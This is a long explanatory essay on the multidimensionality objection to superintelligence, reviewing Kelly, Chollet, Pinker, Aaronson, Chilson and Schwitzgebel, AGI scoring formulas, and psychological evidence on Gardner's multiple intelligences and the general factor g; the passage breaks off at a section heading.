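# The multidimensionality objection to superintelligence and its replies

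## What the objection says and what it is aimed at

The multidimensionality objection is an argument against the idea of superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Its proponents hold that intelligence is a bundle of many separate abilities, so there is no single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person, and the phrase "smarter than humans" refers to nothing. Some also conclude that self-reinforcing, runaway growth in machine intelligence is impossible, or that fears of superintelligence are misplaced.

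The AI of 2026 shows the kind of unevenness they have in mind. That year AI agents proved a major result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by showing that solutions can blow up in finite time under an outside force. In November a team at Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 very easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (four). Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies got these wrong.

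The exam groups its questions into families of four close variants. On its strictest score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers correctly across the variants and repeated runs. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of answers right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent on the strict score. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced an earlier model in the same line, reported two new results on the gaps between prime numbers and record scores in mathematics and science.

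The contrast is real, but the exam exaggerates it. It includes only seed questions that at least one of five trial models got wrong, so its scores reflect known weak spots rather than how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The top five models also solved every question family when given four tries, so their main problem on these questions is inconsistency.

### Profiles and scales

An ability profile lists a system's level on each of several separate abilities. For example, if mathematics and reading pictures are each marked out of 100, a person might score 50 and 90, and a machine 95 and 60. A realistic profile would have many more entries, but two are enough to show the problem.

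Deciding which of the two is more intelligent requires reducing each profile to one number, and the result depends on how much each ability counts. With equal weights, the machine averages 77.5 and the person 70. If reading pictures counts three times as much as mathematics, the person leads by 80 to about 69. The machine leads only if mathematics carries more than 40 percent of the weight, and the marks provide no basis for choosing that weight.

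In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe a "linear model of intelligence". This is the assumption that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent, with a single number for each mind. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of growth, so someone who predicts exponential growth in AI can also hold the linear model, and may depend on it.

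The machine in the example has a jagged profile, meaning that it is far above the human level on some abilities and below it on others. The word "jagged" is common among AI researchers. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains "jagged intelligence" as the idea that the boundary between what AI can and cannot do is jagged.

How jagged a profile looks depends partly on how finely one divides the abilities. "Mathematics" was one entry above, but it also includes many different abilities. The mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed this in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He found the results extraordinarily impressive, but wrote that the models did not seem better than all humans at all aspects of the subject. He inferred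 this from their speed, since models that work so much faster than people would have produced many more results if they were better at everything.

### The machines in question

The objection has three main targets, and their definitions differ more than the shared talk of "superintelligence" suggests.

The objection's oldest target is the "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. "Intelligence explosion" now covers any process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones, at a growing rate.

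Good's definition uses no scale, only a list of activities at which the machine outperforms humans. A scale appears more openly in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), where the philosopher David Chalmers quotes Good's passage and rebuilds it as an argument in numbered steps. The steps go from AI at the human level, to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, to superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. These distances make sense only if there is something to measure. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and that someone might question both assumptions. He adopts a measure covering all systems as a simplification and promises to consider later how the argument might work without one.

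Most of the later debate uses the definition in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition compares performance domain by domain, and "virtually" allows a few exceptions without fixing how many. But the book also draws intelligence as a line, and that drawing provoked Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who wrote the best-known version of the objection. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, Kelly rejects a graph that puts a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end, as if intelligence were loudness in decibels.

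*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher standard. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that beats large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Such a group would have tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and the ASI must beat them reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people grow more capable as their tools improve. Without some such limit, the human team could always win by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem.

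This definition excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which surpass people at the game of Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, because each excels in only one domain. The DeepMind team takes its theoretical basis from the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure that averages performance over all computable tasks. The team adds that actual systems may well still have jagged profiles.

Whether superintelligence already exists can depend on the definition. The economist Noah Smith wrote in his newsletter Noahpinion in 2026 that AGI or ASI "is certainly here", while noting that AI's capabilities are "spiky in different ways than ours". That cannot be true in DeepMind's sense. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that top its own capabilities index, on some of its staff's real work tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports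 that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, which leaves them some way from beating ten thousand experts at nearly everything.

### Three conclusions from one premise

Critics have drawn three conclusions from the premise that intelligence has many dimensions: that nobody can rank minds, that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and that superintelligence poses no danger. None of them follows from the premise alone, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

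A critic who argues from many dimensions to the claim that nobody can rank people and machines needs two more premises. One is that their profiles will always cross, as the two in the example do, and the other is that no choice of weights is better than the rest. The argument fails without the first premise, because a second machine that scored 95 in mathematics and 92 in reading pictures would lead the person under any weights. Kelly supplies this premise by predicting that no single entity will outperform people at everything they do, since every design, biological or artificial, has to trade one strength against another. That is a claim about engineering, and it does not follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

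The conclusion that intelligence cannot explode needs other premises. One possible premise is that an explosion requires a single quantity that grows with each generation of machines. A critic who relies on it has to explain why skill at designing machines, the one activity Good's argument depends on, could not be used to produce more of the same skill. Kelly gives two other reasons in his essay. He argues that every dimension of thought has a limit, which may not be far above the human level. He also argues that creating new kinds of mind takes experiments, data, and trial and error, which no amount of thinking can replace. He therefore expects a range of new kinds of mind, "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". Both reasons could hold even if intelligence were a single dimension, since a single scale can have an upper limit and the research needed to move up it can be slow.

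To rule out large-scale harm from AI, the objection must also assume either that only a machine better than people at nearly everything could cause it, or that machines will stay behind people in the abilities it requires. Kelly himself calls superhuman AI a remote but possible threat to human existence. He compares it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern city planning. He ends by conceding that he could be wrong and that a universal metric for intelligence might yet be found.

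### The dispute since 2017

Kelly's essay first ran in *Wired* on April 25, 2017, as *The AI Cargo Cult*. It sets five "heresies" against five assumptions that Kelly found behind the fear of an AI takeover. The first heresy is that intelligence is not a single dimension. Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly: "superhuman" AI is bullshit* followed two days later. The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He observed that all five heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since it "only needs to outperform us".

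At the end of that year the argument shifted from how intelligences rank to how they grow. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He denied that general intelligence exists, partly on the basis of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats another when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that citing the theorem this way was "not a promising sign". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had coined the term "seed AI" for a machine that starts such an explosion, answered Chollet almost paragraph by paragraph on December 6 in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments against an explosion did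 not work, not that one would happen. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, found Chollet's essay through Aaronson's blog and responded three days after Yudkowsky in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017).

When the dispute returned in 2025, it was more about how far AI could surpass human ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", held that there are relatively few real-world tasks where human limitations leave AI room to pull far ahead, as it did in chess. For instance, they think trained people already forecast elections nearly as well as possible. Smith made a similar suggestion at about the same time. In March 2026, Chollet returned to the subject in a series of posts quoted in Noahpinion. He wrote that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, not an unbounded quantity like height, and that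 improving it is like "making the ball rounder". A ratio is a single number, so this version of Chollet's case doesn't need the premise that intelligence has many dimensions.

The evidence has also changed. In 2017, Chollet's examples of specialized machines were programs that play Go or sort images into 10,000 categories, and Kelly's were the pocket calculator and Google's search engine. A single model in 2026 can write proofs and code and interpret pictures, though unevenly. Smith, who takes the idea of a ceiling seriously, also finds that the tasks that people still do better than the models tend to disappear almost as fast as anyone identifies them. Gowers wrote that his own survey of what the models could and could not do would before long be of interest mainly as a record of early August 2026.

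## The argument that minds cannot be ranked on one scale

If intelligence is a single quantity, all minds can be ranked on one scale, and a machine that keeps moving up the scale must at some point pass humans. In an essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly gives several arguments against such a scale and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Much of what he says is right, but it does not support so strong a conclusion.

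### Kelly's space of minds

Kelly starts with evolution. Before Darwin, people arranged living things on a ladder with humans above the other animals, and a popular version survives in which fish lead up to reptiles, then mammals, then people. Kelly prefers a chart by the biologist David Hillis, a disk with the earliest life at the center and every living species on the rim. Cockroaches and ferns come from as long a line of successful reproduction as humans do, so all are equally evolved. This is true but has little to do with intelligence. Species on the rim can still be ranked by weight or running speed. The disk therefore undercuts one bad argument for ranking minds on a ladder, but it doesn't show that they can't be ranked.

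The argument from animals is stronger. Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a horse, a gorilla and a squirrel. Zoologists have no single measure of intelligence, only many measures for many types of cognition. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly allows that all these animals may share some general intelligence, but nobody has a way to measure it.

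Kelly's list suits his argument, though. In a summary of their paper on Schwitzgebel's blog (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate the linear model with a different list: nematode, frog, cat, ape, human. They reject the model, but most readers will find that order much easier to accept than any order of the octopus and the horse. Kelly's examples show that some pairs of minds are hard to rank, but not that all pairs are.

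Kelly replaces the ladder with a space of possible minds. Each type of thinking has its own continuum, and a mind combines many types, much as an orchestra varies in pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness. The human combination includes deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional intelligence and several kinds of memory. It evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so Kelly places it in a corner of the space rather than at the center. Machines occupy other regions and already surpass people in some types of thinking, such as arithmetic. Kelly expects engineers to invent types of thinking that exist nowhere in biology, much as they invented flight with a propeller and a fixed wing. He thinks "different" is the accurate word for a mind of this kind when it solves a problem that people could not, though people will want to call it smarter.

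He does not keep to this himself. He compares minds one ability at a time when he writes that squirrels exceed humans in one type of cognition and that future AIs will exceed humans in many. He also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people, and he supports this with a physical analogy. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything the person's body can do. The same may hold for minds, but his prediction still describes the machine he rules out clearly enough that anyone could recognize it.

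Kelly's closing concession that he could be wrong has the same problem. He puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero", but a meaningless phrase can't have a probability. By the end, he is making an empirical claim that a kind of machine he understands is unlikely to exist.

### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. A mind can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and badly with others.

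They argue against the familiar sequence in which AI starts out narrow, reaches human-level AGI and then becomes superintelligent. The sequence is still in use. Four months after their draft, Genewein and colleagues placed AGI and superintelligence on "a continuum of intelligence" and argued that the thresholds therefore need no precise definition.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the middle of the sequence, human-level intelligence, a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it when machines meet it, as they did after computers mastered chess. It is arguably unprincipled because nothing singles out the human species. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they do badly at human tasks such as spelling, so machines could be measured against apes instead. Humans also have small working memories, find abstract logic hard, cannot echolocate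 as dolphins do, and would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also argues that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. Genewein and colleagues partly address this by specifying the median person, but somebody still has to choose the tasks.

The argument depends mainly on the charge of vagueness. Suppose someone lists every type of cognitive task, gives each a weight, scores a system on all of them and combines the scores with a formula, perhaps one that includes a penalty for serious weaknesses. Call this method Model X, and suppose it gives the system an intelligence level of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

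*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from a leading theory of human cognition. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total, and a score of 100 percent means the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objected to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 percent on processing speed and zero on storing long-term memories would still get nine percentage points for speed, and Reynolds doubted that a system that can't retain anything new should be called generally intelligent.

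Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, kept the ten abilities and changed the formula. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati replaced it with a family of averages controlled by a number *p*:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of abilities and each *s* is the score on one of them. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. When *p* is 0, the geometric mean replaces the formula, multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. For very negative *p*, the result approaches the lowest score.

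| Rule for combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure (averaged over *p* from −1 to 1) | 7% | 24% |

Depending on the measure, GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI, a quarter of the way, or nowhere. Even a technical detail can change the result. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number. A number ten thousand times smaller would have cut the geometric mean from 16 percent to about 6 percent. Fourati prefers the measure in the last row, but grants that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

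Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right on this point. They admit that a single scale would be partly justified if a faculty of general intelligence underlay performance in many domains, but they doubt that people have one, and cite Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. They therefore propose dropping the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. In their view, every mind is narrow in some ways and general to some degree.

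### Savant systems

For an alternative they turn to the philosopher Susan Schneider. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that people and AI systems are becoming parts of planet-wide networks, and on the way sorts advanced AI into new categories. A "strict AGI" would match a normal human's behavior across cognitive tasks. A "savant system" has extreme abilities and significant deficits relative to people. "Hyperintelligence" is her umbrella term for savant systems and superintelligence together. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the idea of savant syndrome deeply problematic.)

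Schneider's savants were the chatbots of the time. They could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they fabricated answers and echoed their users' opinions. She still counts them as general intelligences because they combine material across subjects and across text, images and sound. But she expects they will never be strict AGIs. Even if engineers repaired every deficit, they would also have to weaken the superhuman skills, which they have no reason to do. A savant system could therefore become superintelligent without passing through a humanlike stage, and anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as the warning sign would miss the arrival of superintelligence.

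Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and call hyperintelligence much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything. By hyperintelligence they must mean savant systems, since Schneider's umbrella term also includes superintelligence. They argue that people will probably keep an advantage somewhere as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. Schneider leaves the matter open. She writes that AI might stay deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality, or that some hybrid of language models and symbolic programs might become superintelligent.

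A different architecture is a good reason to expect a machine to have an unfamiliar pattern of strengths. It is a weaker reason to expect some of the machine's abilities to stay below the human level, because a machine slightly ahead of people at some tasks and vastly ahead at others would also have an unfamiliar pattern. Predicting that some abilities will stay below that level requires evidence about those particular abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention manual dexterity and the reliable reading of everyday visual scenes. The visual example has already weakened, because the best models did well on *Humanity's First Exam*, which includes pictures of mugs and neon signs.

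Their view also implies that a bizarre error, on its own, reveals only a blind spot. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, and critics have treated such errors as proof that these systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers fooled by doctored images were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as a sign that they lack general intelligence.

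Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that if intelligence were linear, one egregious error would be enough to place a machine far below people. That seems too quick, since a mind could rank high on a single scale and still have lapses, as when brilliant people lose their keys. The inference works only if every task has a fixed place on the scale and a mind succeeds at all the tasks below its own level. But their advice holds without it. Enthusiasts cannot infer broad ability from a high IQ score, and skeptics cannot infer low intelligence from a miscounted row of coffee mugs. This is a problem for anyone who denies that intelligence has a single scale but also cites chatbots' blunders as evidence that they rank low on it.

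### Pinker's gadgets and Aaronson's Einstein

In June 2022, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debated the language model GPT-3. Pinker took the model's blunders mainly as evidence that it works differently from human language, and he called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" (Aaronson, 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*).

Pinker defines intelligence almost as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do: the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argues that whether a strategy is intelligent depends on both the goal and the environment. In basketball, a strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy can be smart under professional rules but stupid under college rules. He infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and predicts no superintelligence,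 "just better and better gadgets". Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on the blog, pointed out that Pinker's examples are strategies, while the dispute is about the systems that devise them, and one player can work out good strategies under both sets of rules.

Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, so he offers an example, an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson assumes that thinking is a form of computation, so the AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. He then adds fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He concludes that, since nearly anyone would call this superintelligence,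 whether people can build it is a question for engineers, not philosophers.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing quantum physics and world government. He also doubted that speed would help much, because the space of possible theories is too large for a thousandfold faster search to matter and experiments would still take just as long. Aaronson said this switched the argument, since the simulated Einstein would already have the real one's gift for skipping nearly all of the bad theories, in addition to the extra speed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a better objection in the comments. He wrote that speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 a thousandfold would likely produce thousands of mediocre papers, so speed may have little to do with genius.

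The example shows that one mind can rank above another however their abilities are weighted, though this falls short of defining superintelligence. The fast Einstein is as good as the historical one at everything, and faster, so he ranks higher whether physics or politics gets more weight. But he wouldn't necessarily write better novels than Jane Austen. Pinker is right about that, which is why Aaronson needs the other figures in his example.

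Aaronson and Pinker returned to the subject a month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). There Pinker explained that by calling superintelligence incoherent he meant that it is not physically realizable, not that the word is meaningless. People could define it, and would recognize it if they saw it, as they would Superman. He listed it with miracles, perpetual motion machines and square circles. Aaronson answered that the square circle does not belong on the list, because nobody could recognize one, whereas a perpetual motion machine is a clear idea that physics rules out. He took Pinker to have given up the claim that the concept makes no sense, which seems a fair reading. Their remaining disagreement was about whether superintelligence can exist.

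### A missing number and a missing comparison

Two claims run through all these arguments. The first is that no non-arbitrary number measures a mind's overall intelligence, and the second is that minds cannot be compared in intelligence at all. It is easy to treat the first as if it established the second. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) groups both under "commensurability", the assumption that all forms of intelligence are comparable along one dimension or a few.

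The two OpenAI models show why it is a mistake to conclude that a ranking is arbitrary because the scores are. GPT-5's score ranges from zero to 58 percent depending on the formula, but no formula in the table puts GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5 scores higher on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three, so GPT-4 could come out ahead only if a formula counted a higher score on some ability against a system.

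Kelly argues that no single number measures intelligence and then concludes that minds cannot be compared, though he compares them himself in his remarks about squirrels and search engines. Pinker came close to ruling out comparison in June 2022, when he said there were as many intelligences as goals, but he abandoned that position in July with his Superman analogy. Aaronson defends comparison without claiming to have a single measure of intelligence. Schneider in effect defends it too, since she writes of AI that "continues to get smarter" and may come to outdo people in every respect.

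Chilson and Schwitzgebel firmly support the claim about the number but are less consistent about comparison. They want to avoid any overall verdict on "which type of entity is actually smarter and by how much", and they think some alien minds will be hard to compare straightforwardly. Yet they say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They are ranking minds here without an agreed number, which they can do because the plausible metrics agree. Their prediction about savant systems also depends on the assumption that a machine could, in principle, beat people at virtually everything.

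A space of minds does not rule out an order among them. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, accepts such a space and still defines superhuman intelligence as a closer approximation to an ideal of intelligence than humans achieve. However, measuring closeness to that ideal would again require deciding how to weight the different dimensions.

The argument is strong when each of two minds is better than the other at something. The ten-ability test hides such cases because it caps scores at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 and the adult both get full marks for mathematics, no matter how much faster GPT-5 calculates. Without the cap, each would score higher than the other on some abilities, and their ranking could depend on how the abilities were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a single scale discards a huge amount of information to the extent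 that abilities are weakly correlated. Pinker rejects any extension of IQ to machines, but accepts that abilities correlate strongly enough in people for IQ to be useful.

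## Multiple-intelligences theories and the general factor in people

Critics of the single scale often appeal to psychology, where researchers have argued for more than a century about whether people have one intelligence or several. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for instance, cite the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner, who argues in his theory of multiple intelligences that people have several largely independent intelligences rather than one general one. The theory is popular with teachers, but psychologists who build intelligence tests tend to dislike it, and the evidence mostly favors the psychologists. Even if Gardner were entirely right, his theory would do little to rule out superintelligence, and he himself expects machines to acquire every kind of intelligence that people have.

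### Gardner's eight intelligences

Gardner presented the theory in *Frames of Mind* (1983), after research on patients whose brain injuries had damaged some mental abilities and spared others. *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* (Gardner and Moran, 2006) defines an intelligence as a potential to process information, which people can use to solve problems or make things their culture values. The original seven were linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic (skilled movement), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Gardner later added naturalist intelligence, the ability to tell one kind of plant, animal or cloud from another, which he thinks city dwellers use to distinguish cars or perfumes.

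Gardner judges candidate intelligences by eight criteria. Brain damage should be able to destroy or spare the ability on its own, and some savants or prodigies should have it to an extreme degree. It should have a recognizable core operation, a path of development from novice to expert, a plausible evolutionary history and a system of symbols, such as musical notation. Laboratory psychology and test scores should also support the candidate. Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura (2024) report in *Who Owns Intelligence?* that people write to Gardner nearly every week to propose new intelligences, including humor and cooking. They call thinking up candidates a "parlor game" and write that the serious work is convincing a skeptic.

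Part of the dispute is about the word "intelligence". Gardner admits in *Multiple Intelligences in 2026* that if he had called it a theory of multiple talents, even his critics would have agreed and dropped the subject. The choice of word has no bearing on superintelligence, because music counts as a domain under Bostrom's definition whether it takes an intelligence or a talent. The claim that matters is the factual one that strength in one ability does not predict strength in another.

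In the 1930s, decades before Gardner, Louis Thurstone analyzed college students' scores on dozens of tests and found seven "primary mental abilities", including word fluency, spatial visualization and perceptual speed. Robert Sternberg's 1985 theory distinguishes analytical, creative and practical intelligence. Gardner considers it compatible with his own because Sternberg's three intelligences are ways of using an ability. For example, a person can use language to analyze a poem, write one or choose a greeting card. *Contemporary Theories of Intelligence* (Kaufman, Kaufman and Plucker, 2012) describes Gardner's and Sternberg's theories as partly a response to what traditional intelligence tests leave out.

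### The positive manifold

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, in nearly every collection of mental tests. A statistical technique called factor analysis can summarize the pattern with a general factor, or *g*, which accounts for more of the differences between people across the tests than any other factor. Spearman thought *g* reflected something real in the mind, and that every test draws on it as well as on skills specific to that test.

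A simplified case makes it clear where such a factor comes from. Suppose many people take eight tests, and every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 8. Now look for the weighted combination of tests that captures as much of this variance as possible. This is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Since the eight tests are interchangeable here, the best combination weights them equally, and its share of the total is

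$$\frac{1 + 7r}{8}$$

If every pair of eight tests has a correlation of 0.3, the first principal component accounts for 3.1/8, or about 39 percent, of the variance, and each of the other seven accounts for about 9 percent. If the correlation is 0.7, the first component accounts for about 74 percent. If the tests are uncorrelated, it accounts for 12.5 percent, the same as each of the others.

People can have very uneven abilities even when the general factor is large. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that someone above average on one test has about a 60 percent chance of being above average on another, compared with 50 percent if the tests were unrelated. At 0.7 the chance is about 75 percent. So at 0.3 the same data can contain both the general factor that believers in *g* point to, more than four times as large as any other, and the many people Gardner can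 point to who are good with words and bad with maps.

Thurstone's seven abilities also correlated with one another, and he eventually accepted a general factor above them. The leading model today, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is a hierarchy of this kind. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom and around ten broad ones in the middle, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. Carroll put *g*, the general factor, at the top, but Horn did not believe in it. The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* come from the middle level.

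### Tests of Gardner's theory

Gardner and a colleague, Joseph Walters, once wrote that a significant correlation among the faculties, on appropriate tests, would invalidate their supposed independence, as Waterhouse (2023) recounts in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*. Such a result would count against the theory.

Visser's *Beyond g* looked for a general factor across the eight intelligences in Howard Gardner's theory. She gave 200 participants two tests for each intelligence and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. Most of the domains included nonverbal tests. The scores showed a positive manifold and a large general factor. All the purely cognitive tests correlated with general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests did not. The research led to a 2006 journal article of the same name, written with Michael Ashton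 and Philip Vernon.

Visser's results are evidence against eight independent intelligences, although musical and movement abilities do seem to be separate from the rest, as Gardner would expect. Gardner maintains that any informed test specialist would concede that linguistic, logical and spatial faculties are separate, and that strength in one predicts neither strength nor weakness in the others. These faculties may be separate, but Visser's results contradict the claim about prediction. The case for an independent naturalist intelligence is the weakest, because the two tests most closely tied to the general factor were a classification task from that domain and a test of mathematical reasoning.

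Gardner replied that the tests correlated only because they all relied on language and logic. Visser and her coauthors answered that a correlation depends on whether the people who do better on one test also do better on another, regardless of whether the items use words or reasoning. This doesn't fully answer Gardner, because if every test required good reading, good readers would do well on all of them, and the correlations would reveal little about musical or spatial ability. But the nonverbal tests make it less likely that reading explains the correlations. And if logical ability helps with nearly every test a psychologist can devise, it looks rather like a general intelligence.

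Results from other studies are more mixed than Waterhouse's verdict suggests. One study gave 294 children tasks based on six of Gardner's intelligences and a conventional aptitude battery. A single factor covered all of Gardner's tasks, which Waterhouse counts against his theory. But the study found no general factor across the two sets of tests, which is also a problem for *g*, unless the children were only responding to two styles of testing. In another study, the best-fitting model, which still didn't fit well, treated the intelligences as correlated but partly distinct. There are no standard tests of the eight intelligences, so these results are hard to combine.

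Defenders of the theory also appeal to brain research. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education*, a 2018 review, matches more than 500 studies of brain function to skills within the eight intelligences. Waterhouse objects that brain networks serve many functions at once and that no researcher has directly looked for a brain basis for the intelligences. Even a clean match would not show that the intelligences are independent in Gardner's sense, because two abilities can use different parts of the brain and still correlate across people, just as left-arm strength correlates with right-arm strength.

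Gardner's position on what could refute his theory has shifted. In 2006, Gardner and Moran allowed that researchers could develop tests of each intelligence and check how they correlate. But they added that correlations might reflect how the intelligences interact in a "searchlight" profile, where several are about equally strong, or a "laserlike" one, where one or two overshadow the rest. Twenty years later, Gardner holds that no experiment can prove the theory right or wrong, and compares it to work in geology and evolutionary biology. He does say he might merge musical and spatial intelligence if he became convinced they were highly correlated. These statements are hard to reconcile with the condition he once set with Walters. If the theory can accommodate both correlated and uncorrelated scores, it makes no prediction about test scores.

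### Correlation without a common cause

The problems with Gardner's theory of eight intelligences do not prove that people have a single faculty of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold, but psychologists have found at least two ways this pattern could arise without a single faculty.

One is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. They suggested that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary follows explanations in arithmetic more easily, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In a simple version, each ability would reach some level *K* on its own, depending on genes and circumstances, and every other ability adds a small boost. The final level *x* of ability *i* is then

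$$x_i = K_i + m\sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

where *m* is the size of the boost. Take eight abilities whose *K* values are completely independent and equally spread out, and let each ability gain 7 percent of the level of every other (*m* = 0.07). The final levels then correlate at about 0.3, which is enough to produce the 39 percent component in the earlier calculation. A general factor appears in the scores although the model contains no general ability.

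The other is process overlap theory, from Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016). They argue that solving a test problem takes several mental processes. Some are specific, such as rotating a shape, while others are useful in many kinds of test, such as controlling attention and holding information in memory. The widely used ones act as bottlenecks, limiting the result however strong the others are. Someone who loses track halfway through a puzzle fails it no matter how well they rotate shapes. Different tests draw on overlapping sets of these processes, so scores correlate even though no single process accounts for all the correlations. On this view, *g* summarizes people's scores but doesn't cause them, just as a stock market index summarizes share prices without causing them to rise.

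The positive manifold can't decide between these accounts and Spearman's, because all of them predict it.

### Multiple intelligences in the debate about AI

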